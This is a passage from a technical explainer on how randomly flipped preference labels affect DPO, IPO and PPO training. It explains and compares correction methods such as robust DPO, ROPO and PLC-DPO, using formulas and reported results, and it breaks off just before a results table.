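where $N$ is the number of pairs and $C$ depends on how tight the clusters are. Solving for $N$ shows that the dataset must grow roughly as $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, apart from the logarithm. Im and Li also trained Llama-3.1-8B on questions about an assistant's personality, and found that accuracy declined at different speeds depending on the distribution of the data. Choosing between two tokens is much simpler than writing a full response, so the result supports the shape of the relationship more than any particular threshold.

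Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, tested the effect of flipped labels on ordinary responses by flipping up to 30% of the labels in 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on these pairs for two epochs (passes over the dataset). A reward model then compared its responses with those of a model trained by DPO on the original labels. A win rate of 50% would mean that the flips did no harm. DPO's win rate was 45.9% with 10% of the labels flipped, 41.7% with 20% and 34.5% with 30%. By the formula, the noisiest dataset was equivalent to about 3,200 clean pairs. The original labels already contained errors, so the true flip rates were somewhat higher.

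### Memorised flips

A large network can also memorise individual wrong labels. Suppose one response is always better, 20% of labels are flipped, and the policy favours the better response by a margin of 2. DPO gives a correctly labelled pair a weight of 0.119 and a flipped one a weight of 0.881. The correct labels contribute $0.8 \times 0.119 = 0.095$ to the average update and the flipped ones $0.2 \times 0.881 = 0.176$, so the margin falls towards 1.39, where the two contributions are equal.

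This balance holds only if an update on one pair carries over to similar pairs. If training repeats the same pairs many times, a network with enough capacity can fit each pair separately. The margins of flipped pairs then become negative while the others keep rising, and the model learns the wrong labels too.

The experiment by Luo and colleagues shows signs of this in its second epoch. With the original labels, the second epoch raised DPO's accuracy on held-out clean pairs from 64.7% to 66.7%. With 10% of labels flipped, accuracy stayed at 65.5%. It fell from 65.7% to 64.8% with 20% flipped, and from 65.9% to 65.3% with 30% flipped. These differences are small, and the second epoch still improved the win rate at every flip rate, so stopping after one epoch would have been a mistake here.

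### What changes with PPO

In PPO, the flips affect the policy through the reward model. With unlimited data, they shrink the gaps between the reward model's scores, so at a fixed $\beta$ the policy stays closer to the reference. With limited data, the scores also contain errors, and PPO searches for high-scoring responses. If a hundred responses are equally good and their scores differ only by error, the one with the largest error in its favour scores highest. Because PPO keeps generating new responses, it has more opportunities than DPO to find such errors.

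Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, measured how the achievable reward depends on the amount of preference data. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human labellers and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 of the large model's preferences. For each test prompt, they then used the smaller model's score to select among 8,192 responses, either by taking the best of $N$ or by reweighting the responses as the optimal KL-penalised policy would.

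The highest achievable true reward grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. In a noisy version, drawing each label at random from the Bradley-Terry model changed 33.6% of the labels. The same curve still fitted well, explaining 95–96% of the variation for the two smaller reward models, compared with 99% without noise. The largest reward model had no noisy run.

This result is encouraging but does not settle the case of random flips. Unlike random flips, Bradley-Terry noise mostly changes the labels of pairs with similar scores, where the wrong choice is only slightly worse. The experiments also did not use PPO. If the curve holds for random flips, losing a fixed share of the information matters less in a large dataset. For example, dividing 300,000 comparisons by 2.8 reduces $\log M$ only from 12.6 to 11.6.

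Aouad and colleagues also argue that the permitted KL divergence from the reference should grow with $\log M$, because optimising beyond that point risks exploiting the reward model's errors. By the same reasoning, a team with noisier labels should use a slightly stronger KL penalty.

### Conservative DPO

The oldest correction for DPO is to treat each label as probably right instead of certainly right. Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, proposed this in 2023 as conservative DPO. It is a form of label smoothing, a common technique for training classifiers. The loss is a weighted average of the DPO loss for the recorded label and the DPO loss for the opposite label:

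$$L_{\text{cons}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m) = L_{\text{DPO}} + \varepsilon m$$

The second form follows from the identity $-\log\sigma(-m) = -\log\sigma(m) + m$. The conservative DPO loss is therefore the ordinary DPO loss plus $\varepsilon$ times the margin $m$.

Differentiating gives a weight of $\sigma(-m) - \varepsilon$, which is DPO's weight minus the flip rate. At a margin of 2 with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the weight is $0.119 - 0.2 = -0.081$. The negative sign reverses the update, which now makes the chosen response less probable relative to the rejected one. The weight is zero when $\sigma(-m) = \varepsilon$, so every pair has a resting margin of

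$$m = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

With conservative DPO, the loss on a single pair is lowest at a margin of 1.39 for a flip rate of 20% and 2.20 for 10%. Ordinary DPO has no such minimum. The minimum limits the damage from memorised flips, because at a 20% flip rate a flipped pair cannot push the policy past a margin of 1.39 in the wrong direction.

However, conservative DPO makes the shrinkage described above worse. Its loss equals the average DPO loss if each recorded label were flipped with probability 0.2. A true preference of 0.9, which the original flips reduced to 0.74, therefore falls to 0.644. The fitted margin is 0.59, compared with 1.05 for ordinary DPO and a true value of 2.20.

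### Robust DPO

Chowdhury and colleagues look for a loss that, when averaged over the random flips, equals the DPO loss on clean labels. Write $L(m)$ for the DPO loss on the recorded label and $L(-m)$ for the loss on the opposite label, and try the combination $a\,L(m) + b\,L(-m)$. If the loss on the true label is $T$ and the loss on the wrong label is $W$, the average of the combination over flips is

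$$\big[(1-\varepsilon)a + \varepsilon b\big]\,T + \big[\varepsilon a + (1-\varepsilon)b\big]\,W$$

The first bracket must be 1 and the second must be 0. Solving the two equations gives the robust DPO loss:

$$L_{\text{rob}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(m) - \varepsilon\,L(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon} = L_{\text{DPO}} - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m$$

Conservative DPO adds the loss for the opposite label, a term that penalises larger margins. Robust DPO subtracts that loss, so the term rewards larger margins instead.

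For a pair with a true margin of 2 and a 20% chance of a flipped label, the robust loss is −0.54 if the label is correct and 2.79 if it is flipped. The average weighted by these probabilities is 0.127, which equals the DPO loss for the same pair with a clean label.

Robust DPO's weight is $\sigma(-m) + \varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which in this example is $0.119 + 0.333 = 0.453$, larger than DPO's. Although the method is meant to reduce the influence of bad labels, it also gives flipped pairs a larger weight, 1.214 instead of 0.881. But correct labels are more common, and the average push towards the better response is $0.8 \times 0.453 - 0.2 \times 1.214 = 0.119$, the same as with clean labels. Robust DPO therefore corrects the average update without identifying which labels are wrong.

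The drawback is that the robust loss has no lower bound on an individual pair. As the margin grows, the DPO loss approaches zero but the bonus keeps growing. With 20% flips, the weight never drops below 0.333. On a large dataset, the flipped pairs counteract this enough to keep the margins finite. But a network that can fit each pair separately can lower the loss indefinitely by increasing every recorded margin, including those of the flipped pairs.

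Random flips also add variance to the robust loss. For a pair with margin $m$ and flip rate $\varepsilon$, the standard deviation is $|m|\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}/(1-2\varepsilon)$. For a margin of 2, this is 1.3 with 20% flips and 4.9 with 40%. Chowdhury and colleagues show that the variance is bounded, but only if the margins are. In practice, training for few epochs and stopping early have to keep the margins bounded.

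### The exact likelihood, and the correction for IPO

Both losses are alternatives to a more obvious one, the negative logarithm of the probability that a flip-prone labeller produces the recorded label:

$$L_{\text{exact}} = -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-m)\big]$$

Luo and colleagues call it the noise-aware likelihood and trace it to work by the statistician J. B. Copas in 1988. Like robust DPO, it recovers the true margin of 2.20 from unlimited data with the right flip rate. Unlike robust DPO, it has a finite range on a single pair, between 0.22 and 1.61 when $\varepsilon = 0.2$. The weights of the four losses at that flip rate are:

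| Margin for the recorded label | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | Exact likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.681 | 1.214 | 0.232 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.833 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.119 | −0.081 | 0.453 | 0.087 |
| 4 | 0.018 | −0.182 | 0.351 | 0.013 |

When the policy contradicts the label (top row), the first three losses give the pair their largest weight. The exact likelihood gives it less weight than it gives a neutral pair, and this weight approaches zero as the contradiction becomes stronger, because a flipped label is then the more plausible explanation. However, the loss is no longer convex in the margin, and a policy that starts out wrong about a pair will learn little from its correct label.

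For IPO the same unbiased correction is much simpler. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that their formula works for other losses as well. When one inserts IPO's squared error and completes the square, the result is again a squared error plus a constant, with the target for $h$ raised from $1/(2\beta)$ to

$$\frac{1}{2\beta(1-2\varepsilon)}$$

Robust IPO is therefore ordinary IPO with a smaller $\beta$. If 20% of labels are flipped, a team that would have used $\beta = 0.1$ on clean labels should use 0.06. This loss does have a lower bound on each pair. A team that already tunes $\beta$ on good validation data will make most of the correction without knowing the flip rate.

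PPO needs no new formula either. Chowdhury and colleagues train the reward model with the robust loss, replacing the margin with the difference between two scores, and then run PPO as usual. They call this robust PPO.

### What a better loss can recover

In simulations from October 2026, Luo and colleagues separate the damage a loss can repair from the damage it cannot. They replace the language model with a linear model, in which each pair has a list of numerical features and its margin is a weighted sum of them. Training estimates the weights. The direction of the weight vector determines which response wins each comparison, and its length scales the margins.

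If flips are independent of the features and the features have a symmetric distribution, then with unlimited data DPO's estimate is too short but points in the right direction. The simulations confirm this for Gaussian features. They cover datasets of 2,000 and 8,000 pairs, 10 and 50 features, and flip rates up to 40%, with 100 repetitions of each setting. Every method chose its settings on clean validation labels. The relative error, which counts mistakes in both direction and length, was:

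| Flip rate | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | Exact likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| 10% | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| 20% | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 40% | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

Robust DPO and the exact likelihood remove much of the error when any labels are flipped. Conservative DPO increases the error at every flip rate, as expected from the double shrinkage.

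The corrected losses barely changed the direction of the estimate, however. Averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%, DPO's estimate was 22 degrees away from the true direction, and all the corrected losses came within one degree of that figure. A fit to the correct labels was off by only 9 degrees. Flips make DPO's estimate less precise without systematically turning it, and no loss restored that precision. A developer who cares only about which of two responses ranks higher would have gained almost nothing by changing the loss.

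The result depends on the flips being random. When Luo and colleagues made flips more common in pairs with a certain feature and skewed the features' distribution, the error in direction rose to 34 degrees for both DPO and robust DPO.

### Tests on language models

The first test of robust DPO, by Chowdhury and colleagues in 2024, used GPT-2 Large, an old model with under a billion parameters. They gave it the first 20 tokens of IMDb film reviews and trained it to continue them with positive reviews. A sentiment classifier scored the results from 0 to 1 and supplied the true preferences. After removing pairs with nearly equal scores, they had 10,000 training pairs. They flipped 40% of the labels and gave the corrected losses the exact flip rate.

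| Method | Mean score with 40% flips |
|---|---|
| DPO | 0.88 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.82 |
| SLiC | 0.90 |
| Robust DPO | 0.99 |
| PPO | 0.78 |
| Conservative PPO | 0.87 |
| Robust PPO | 0.94 |

DPO and PPO both scored 0.99 on clean labels, so robust DPO removed all of the measured drop in score from flipped labels, and robust PPO removed about three quarters of it. The spread of the scores suggests that nearly every review was either clearly positive or clearly negative. If so, about 12% of standard DPO's reviews and 22% of standard PPO's would have been negative with flipped labels.

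By the sample-cost formula, 10,000 pairs with 40% flips are equivalent to only 400 clean ones. Robust DPO's full recovery suggests that 400 clean pairs would have been enough for such an easy task. The published results also don't include variation between training runs, and DPO's score, at least, was unstable, at 0.93 after 200 steps, 0.72 after 400 and 0.88 after 600. Memorisation through repetition cannot explain the drop, because training had not yet repeated any pair. The IPO run used no correction and might have done much better with a smaller $\beta$.

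Conservative smoothing made DPO worse but PPO better. This may be because smoothing prevents the reward model from giving extreme scores, which PPO would otherwise optimise towards, whereas in DPO it acts directly on the policy and limits useful changes too.

The 2026 experiment on UltraFeedback is harder and more informative. Luo and colleagues gave both corrected losses the true rate of added flips. The win rates against DPO trained on the original labels, after two epochs, were:

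| Flip rate | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.9% | 43.9% | 49.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 36.6% | 46.6% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 29.9% | 40.0% |

Robust DPO recovered 85% of the lost performance at a flip rate of 10%, 59% at 20% and 35% at 30%. This decline is expected if a loss function can restore the margins but not the lost information. Conservative DPO did worse than ordinary DPO at every flip rate, as it had in the simulations.

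After a single epoch, robust DPO was never more than half a percentage point ahead of ordinary DPO. This is probably because all margins are close to zero early in training, where the weights in the table are 0.5 for DPO, 0.3 for conservative DPO and 0.833 for robust DPO, whatever the label. The three updates then differ only by a constant factor, which optimisers such as Adam largely cancel, so the choice of loss matters little until the margins have grown.

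All runs used $\beta = 0.01$, so the experiment doesn't show how much a smaller $\beta$ would have helped ordinary DPO catch up with robust DPO. In the same test, two methods that correct individual pairs stayed above 50% at every flip rate. The next section compares such methods.

Weighting individual pairs does not always correct for random flips. *TUR-DPO* (Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues, 2026) reduces a pair's weight when the reasoning in its two responses looks uncertain. The weight is the same whichever response the labeller chose, so a correct label and a flipped label on the same pair count equally. The paper also proves a bound of about $(1-w_{\min})\,\varepsilon$ on the bias from flips, where $w_{\min}$ is the smallest permitted weight, but the bound compares weighted with unweighted training on the same noisy labels. It is zero when all weights are 1, even though the flips still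 harm training in that case.

### Setting the flip rate

The flip rate $\varepsilon$ should exclude ordinary disagreement about close pairs, which the Bradley-Terry model already accounts for. A rate calculated from overall agreement, such as the 16% for InstructGPT, counts part of that disagreement twice. The error rate on test pairs with an obvious winner is a better estimate.

Errors in the two directions have very different costs. If a developer assumes a flip rate of $\varepsilon'$, robust DPO with unlimited data fits a preference of $(\tilde p - \varepsilon')/(1-2\varepsilon')$. For the earlier pair with a true preference of 0.9 and a true flip rate of 20%, this gives:

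| Assumed flip rate | Fitted preference | Fitted margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 20% | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 25% | 0.98 | 3.89 |
| 30% | none (formula gives 1.10) | grows without limit |

Setting the assumed flip rate too low leaves some of the shrinkage in the margins, while setting it too high exaggerates them and can remove the optimum altogether. The pairs on which labellers agree most put an upper limit on the flip rate. If labellers choose the same response 95% of the time on some pairs, the rate cannot be more than 5%, and assuming 10% would push the margins of those pairs towards infinity. Assuming flips in clean data also increased the error in the simulations, to 0.45 for robust DPO compared with 0.16 for ordinary DPO.

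If the flip rate hasn't been measured, one can try several values. Chowdhury and colleagues tried 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% on HH-RLHF, and 10% gave the best accuracy on held-out labels. With Llama-2-7B, robust DPO at this setting improved the win rate over the supervised model by 51%, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for conservative DPO. But the researchers chose the rate using robust DPO's accuracy on part of the test set, which may have slightly favoured that method.

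The held-out labels in such a search usually contain flips too. Accuracy still ranks the candidates correctly on average, but the differences shrink. With 20% flips, for example, true accuracies of 80% and 70% appear as 68% and 62%. The average loss on noisy labels is misleading, however. With unlimited noisy labels, it would always be lowest at an assumed flip rate of zero, because ordinary DPO is the method that fits the noisy probabilities.

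The final choice of loss should rest on a comparison of generated responses, because accuracy can be misleading even on clean labels. After two epochs in the experiment by Luo and colleagues, conservative DPO had the highest accuracy on clean held-out pairs at every flip rate (66.2% on average, compared with 64.6% for robust DPO) but the lowest win rate. The baseline should be ordinary DPO with a retuned $\beta$, and robust DPO is worth trying with its flip rate set slightly below the measured one. There is little to gain from robust DPO when the measured rate is under 10%, because its advantage at exactly 10%, with the rate of added flips known, was 3.5 percentage points.

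## Finding and correcting individual bad pairs

Robust DPO corrects the average update, but it cannot recover the information lost to flipped labels. A method that identified the flipped pairs could recover it, because a pair known to be flipped is as informative as a clean one. The policy's own margins can help identify these pairs, since a wrong label will often contradict what the policy has learned from the other pairs.

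### Four ways to treat a suspect pair

A suspect pair can be dropped, given less weight, reversed or treated as a tie. Reversing swaps the chosen and rejected responses. Treating a pair as a tie means averaging the loss for the recorded label and the loss for its opposite, which gives a minimum at a margin of zero. If the policy contradicts the label with a margin of −2, DPO's update changes as follows:

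| Action | Size of the update | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the pair | 0.88 | Towards the recorded choice |
| Halve its weight | 0.44 | Towards the recorded choice |
| Treat it as a tie | 0.38 | Towards the recorded choice, until the margin is zero |
| Drop it | 0 | None |
| Reverse it | 0.12 | Away from the recorded choice |

Labelling a pair as a tie trains the policy to prefer neither response, while dropping the pair leaves the policy's preference alone. A tie therefore suits two equally good thank-you notes, but not a pair whose label is merely doubtful. Reversing the label recovers the most information if the label is wrong, but does the most damage if it is right.

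The same options exist for the reward model in the two-stage route.

### The probability that a label is right

Suppose the flip rate is $\varepsilon$ and the policy's margin $m$ is accurate, so that a careful labeller would choose the recorded winner with probability $\sigma(m)$. The recorded label can then arise in two ways. Either the labeller preferred that response and no flip occurred, which has probability $(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m)$, or the labeller preferred the other response and the label was flipped, which has probability $\varepsilon\,\sigma(-m)$. By Bayes' rule, the probability $c$ that no flip occurred is

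$$c = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-m)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \log\frac{c}{1-c} = m + \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

The second form is easier to use. The log-odds that a label is right equal the margin plus a constant. The constant is 1.39 when 20% of labels are flipped and 2.20 when 10% are.

| Margin for the recorded label | Label right, 10% flips | Label right, 20% flips |
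|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| −2 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Disagreement between the policy and a label is therefore only weak evidence that the label is wrong. If 20% of labels are flipped, a label with a margin of −1 under the policy still has a 60% chance of being right, and reversing it makes sense only if the margin is below −1.39.

Even a perfect policy could not find every flip, because people sometimes prefer the weaker response without making a mistake. Luo and colleagues calculate that, for a pair with one label, a known true margin $d$ and an even chance of having been flipped, the best possible guess about whether it was flipped is wrong with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$, which is 12% at a margin of 2. They also prove that finding every flip in a dataset of $n$ pairs requires margins of order $\log n$. For 20,000 pairs that is about 10, which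 means people would prefer the better response 99.995% of the time, and few real pairs are that clear.

The scale of the margins also matters. Several experiments below use $\beta = 0.01$, at which a margin of −2 requires the rejected response to gain 200 more units of log-probability than the chosen one. Most raw margins are much closer to zero, so the formula's output stays near its starting value of $1-\varepsilon$. Some methods therefore divide each margin by the typical spread of margins in the data.

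### Using the probability as a soft label

The simplest use of $c$ is to weight the two possible losses, as $c\,L(m) + (1-c)\,L(-m)$, where $L(m)$ is the DPO loss. Holding $c$ fixed during the update gives the pair a weight of $c - \sigma(m)$. At a margin of −2 with 20% flips, the weight is $0.35 - 0.12 = 0.23$, compared with 0.88 for DPO.

Training can alternate between calculating $c$ for every pair and minimising the mixed loss. This is a case of expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard method for data with a hidden cause. The flip rate can be learned too, by setting it to the average of $1-c$ after each pass. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) describes RE-PO, a method by Cao and colleagues, as using an EM-style probability of this kind to weight the recorded and reversed directions. If the flip rate is fixed and $c$ is recalculated before every step, the updates are identical to those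 from training on the exact likelihood for random flips. EM adds a way to estimate the flip rate and an estimate for each pair that a person can inspect.

A single flip rate is unrealistic for a dataset that mixes difficult proofs with questions about capital cities. Xu and colleagues therefore let the flip rate $\varepsilon$ vary between pairs in flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO). A logistic regression predicts $\varepsilon$ from the average and absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, log-probabilities and implicit rewards. Training alternates between updating the regression and updating the policy, using the exact-likelihood loss with each pair's own $\varepsilon$.

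Suppose the regression predicts a flip rate of 45% for a pair of proofs and 5% for a pair of answers about a capital city. If the policy contradicts both labels with a margin of −1, the label on the proofs has a 31% chance of being right, and the label on the answers about the capital has an 87% chance. A pair with a predicted flip rate of 50% has no effect on the policy, and above 50% the update reverses direction.

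With only one label per pair, a high flip rate can look the same as a close comparison. If 70% of the labels on similar pairs favour one kind of response, the true preference for it might be 70% with no flips or 90% with 25% of labels flipped. FA-DPO has to separate the two through its choice of features, and Luo and colleagues note that its estimates are consistent only if its model of the flips is correct. Because the features are the same whichever response won, the regression cannot represent labellers who make mistakes only in favour of the longer response.

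### Weighting and filtering by loss

Dr. DPO, which Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) introduce in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, does not estimate a flip rate at all. It replaces the average DPO loss with

$$L_{\text{Dr}} = -\beta' \log\Big(\text{average of } \sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}\Big)$$

This multiplies each pair's ordinary update by a factor proportional to $\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}$, so pairs with a high loss count for less. With $\beta' = 1$, the factor is 7.4 times larger at a margin of +2 than at −2. This exactly cancels the extra weight DPO gives to contradicted pairs, so pairs at these two margins have equal influence. The ratio is 55 at $\beta' = 0.5$ and 2.7 at $\beta' = 2$, and the loss approaches ordinary DPO as $\beta'$ grows.

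This formula gives high-loss pairs less weight, because it chooses the reweighting under which the labels look most probable. Wu and colleagues present it as protection against the worst-case distribution of pairs, but worst-case training usually gives high-loss examples more weight. If all the margins are close to zero, as they tend to be at $\beta = 0.01$, the factors are nearly equal and Dr. DPO hardly differs from DPO.

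*ROPO* (2024) alternates between training the policy and removing the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. Liang, Chen and colleagues argue that DPO's loss is a poor guide to which pairs to remove. If 30% of labels are flipped and 60% of people favour the better response in each pair, a flipped label is sure to have a higher DPO loss than a correct one only when the policy's preference probabilities are within four percentage points of their optimum.

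Their loss adds a bounded term to DPO's:

$$L_{\text{ROPO}} = \frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\Big[L_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha\,\sigma(-m)\Big]$$

The main experiments use $\alpha = 14$, so the new term dominates. Flipping labels at random with probability $\varepsilon$ changes the term's average from $\sigma(-m)$ to $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-m)$, which has the same optimum as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped. A pair's weight peaks at 1.00 near a margin of zero and falls to 0.59 at −2 and 0.31 at −4, while DPO's weight keeps rising as the margin becomes more negative.

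On TL;DR summaries with artificially flipped labels, 60% of the pairs with the highest ROPO loss were flipped, compared with about 34% of those with the highest DPO loss. The other 40% of the pairs that ROPO would discard had their original labels.

ROPO avoids losing a discarded prompt altogether by sampling new responses to it from the policy. It pairs these with the two original responses, always labels the original as better, and adds the new pair with the lowest loss. The assumption that the original is better becomes doubtful once the policy produces better responses than those in the dataset. Choosing the lowest loss also favours pairs that the policy already ranks in the same order as the label.

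Liang and colleagues tested each part of ROPO with Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, using GPT-4 to compare the responses with those of an older OpenAI model:

| Method | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| New loss only | 89.2% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
| New loss and filtering | 89.4% | 88.2% | 88.1% |
| Full ROPO, with new samples | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% |

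With 40% of labels flipped, the new loss added 3.7 points and filtering added another 1.7, so these results do not support the paper's claim that filtering is the most effective part. Without added flips, the loss lowered the score by 1.4 points. The 2025 conference version of *ROPO* also reports gains under four more practical kinds of noise.

Filtering by loss resembles trimming, an old technique in robust statistics that fits a model while ignoring the worst-fitting examples. It works well against an attacker who flips obvious comparisons at random, because such flips stand out. In one simulation by Luo and colleagues, where only clear comparisons were flipped, trimming caught 94% of the flips, and 95% of the pairs it removed were flipped. An attacker who concentrates the flips on one topic or style is harder to stop, because the model may learn the wrong preference from them. When the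 simulated flips depended on an irrelevant feature and reached 40%, no method recovered the right direction.

### Reversals and ties

PLC-DPO (posterior label correction) can reinforce, reverse or neutralise a pair. Cho and colleagues keep a running mean and standard deviation of the margins and convert each margin into a standardised value $z$. Three scores then compete:

$$\text{clean: } \log \pi_c + \frac{z}{\tau_d}, \qquad \text{flip: } \log \pi_f - \frac{z}{\tau_d}, \qquad \text{tie: } \log \pi_t - \frac{|z|}{\tau_t}$$

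Here the $\pi$ values are initial weights, and $\tau_d$ and $\tau_t$ control how quickly the evidence takes effect. A softmax over the scores gives three weights, which are used to combine the DPO loss, the reversed loss and a loss that pulls the margin to zero. A confidence gate blends the result with ordinary DPO, so when none of the three states is a clear winner, the pair is trained almost as it would be under ordinary DPO. The method needs no extra forward pass and was no slower than DPO in the reported measurements.

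The weights resemble probabilities, but Cho and colleagues describe them only as routing signals. One reason not to read them as probabilities is that $z$ compares a pair's margin with the average margin. Suppose the average is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A pair with a margin of 0.1 then has $z = -0.8$, even though the policy agrees with its label. With equal initial weights and the settings of the main experiments, the pair's flip weight is 0.85, and after the gate about 60% of its loss comes from the reversed label.

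Luo and colleagues propose a more selective alternative, reliability-weighted DPO (RW-DPO). Each pair has its own weight $w$ between 0 and 1, and the model gives the recorded label the probability

$$w\,\sigma(m) + (1-w)\,\sigma(-m)$$

A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, 0.5 makes the pair uninformative and 0 reverses it. If the weights were unconstrained, the model could override every label it contradicted by setting that pair's weight to zero. A penalty on $-\log w$ prevents this and holds the weight at exactly 1 until the contradiction passes a threshold. RW-DPO also divides margins by their spread but does not subtract the average, so only pairs on which the policy contradicts the label can lose weight. In the language-model experiments, the threshold was 0.85 standard deviations and the settings kept every weight above one half, so the method never reversed a pair.

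### Confidence-weighted labels from an AI judge

If a language model labels the pairs, its confidence can supply the pair's reliability without any help from the policy. Let $q$ be the judge's probability that response A is better than response B, and $m$ the margin of A over B. The loss is then

$$-q \log\sigma(m) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-m)$$

which is lowest where the margin equals the log-odds of $q$. A judge that is 90% sure sets a target of 2.20, and one that is 60% sure sets a target of 0.41. The formula has the same shape as conservative DPO, but it does not shrink the margins twice, because the probability replaces a random label instead of smoothing one.

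The confidence has to be calibrated. If labels with a stated confidence of 95% match careful human labels only 80% of the time, $q$ should be 0.8. Averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders of the responses also helps. For example, if a judge gives A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, the average is 0.6, so the pair will have little effect.

### Results for PLC-DPO

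Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on up to four datasets and compared each resulting model with one trained with DPO on the same data. They report results for 57 of the 84 possible combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. A reward model judged the responses.

| Method | Average win rate | Worst win rate |
|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 60.5% | 41.2% |
| "rDPO" | 55.5% | 36.9% |
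| Dr. DPO | 50.3% | 37.6% |
| γ-PO (a separate target margin for each pair) | 49.7% | 42.5% |
| RE-PO | 49.2% | 36.5% |
| ROPO | 46.7% | 12.7% |

It is unclear which method "rDPO" refers to. The list of baselines cites a paper on length-regularised DPO, which penalises differences in length, but "rDPO" is also a common abbreviation for the robust DPO of Chowdhury and colleagues. The appendix on baseline settings does not name the method or give its parameters, so the 55.5% should not count as a result for robust DPO. In a direct comparison by Luo and colleagues, PLC-DPO had an average win rate of 54.0% on flipped data and robust DPO had 45.3%.

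PLC-DPO's average combines very different results across datasets. The method won 60.7% of comparisons on UltraFeedback and 74.3% on HH-Golden, but only 50.6% on Nectar and 50.2% on ORPO-mix. Its largest gain was on HH-Golden, which replaces the chosen responses in HH-RLHF with better ones. The labels in HH-Golden should therefore be fairly reliable, so there was probably little to correct.

In a separate test, Cho and colleagues flipped labels in UltraFeedback at random and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B. The opponent was DPO trained on the original labels, and the prompts came from the Vicuna benchmark:

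| Method | 5% flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 66.9% | 65.6% | 71.3% | 61.9% |
| ROPO | 55.6% | 55.0% | 65.0% | 56.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 51.3% | 46.3% | 43.1% | 33.8% |
| RE-PO | 46.9% | 48.1% | 40.6% | 38.8% |

Vicuna has only 80 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little, and the apparent improvement at 20% is probably due to chance. The gap between the top two methods and the others at 30% is too large to be due to chance.

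The ablations used the same model without added flips and averaged four benchmarks:

| Version | Average win rate against DPO |
|---|---|
| Full PLC-DPO | 59.0% |
| Without the tie state | 57.6% |
| Without running calibration of the margins | 57.5% |
| Lower weight for uncertain pairs, but no correction | 53.4% |
| Without the flip state | 51.6% |
| Without the warm-up and confidence gate | 48.9% |

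Most of the gain depends on reversal. The tie state contributes little, apparently because the method barely distinguishes equal pairs from others. When Cho and colleagues gave a trained policy a set of pairs in which 30% had equal scores, the average tie weight was 0.094 on the equal pairs and 0.084 on the rest. When trained on such data, the method still won 68.5% of comparisons with DPO, while RE-PO won 51.6%.

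### Whether the corrections reach the flipped pairs

A high win rate does not show that a method has found the wrong labels. In the October 2026 simulations by Luo and colleagues, the flipped labels were known and occurred only on clear comparisons. PLC-DPO flagged 95–100% of the flips, but its precision was only 0.30–0.37, so about two thirds of the pairs it flagged had correct labels. RW-DPO found 70–98% of the flips, with a precision of 0.83–0.94. Luo and colleagues designed RW-DPO. They counted a pair as flagged by PLC-DPO whenever "flip" had the largest of the three weights, but PLC-DPO itself makes no such yes-or-no decision.

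What to do with the flagged pairs depends on how precise the flagging is. At a typical setting in this simulation, 75 of 1,000 pairs have flipped labels, and PLC-DPO flags 74 of them along with 140 pairs whose labels are correct.

| Action on the flagged pairs | Pairs left | Wrong labels left | Equivalent clean pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them | 1,000 | 75 | 720 |
| Drop them | 786 | 1 | 780 |
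| Reverse them | 1,000 | 141 | 520 |

The last column uses a sample-size formula that assumes random flips, so it is only a rough guide. Reversing a group of pairs reduces the number of errors only if more than half of them had flipped labels. PLC-DPO mixes the losses instead of reversing every flagged pair, and many of the pairs it wrongly flags are probably close comparisons, where a reversal does less harm. In the simulation, its error in the estimated direction was still smaller than DPO's (6.4 degrees against 8.6), though RW-DPO (5.3) and trimming (5.4) did better.

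Luo and colleagues also ran PLC-DPO and RW-DPO in their UltraFeedback experiment. The win rates below are after two epochs, again against DPO trained on the original labels. The last two columns give the share of each method's total correction that fell on flipped pairs:

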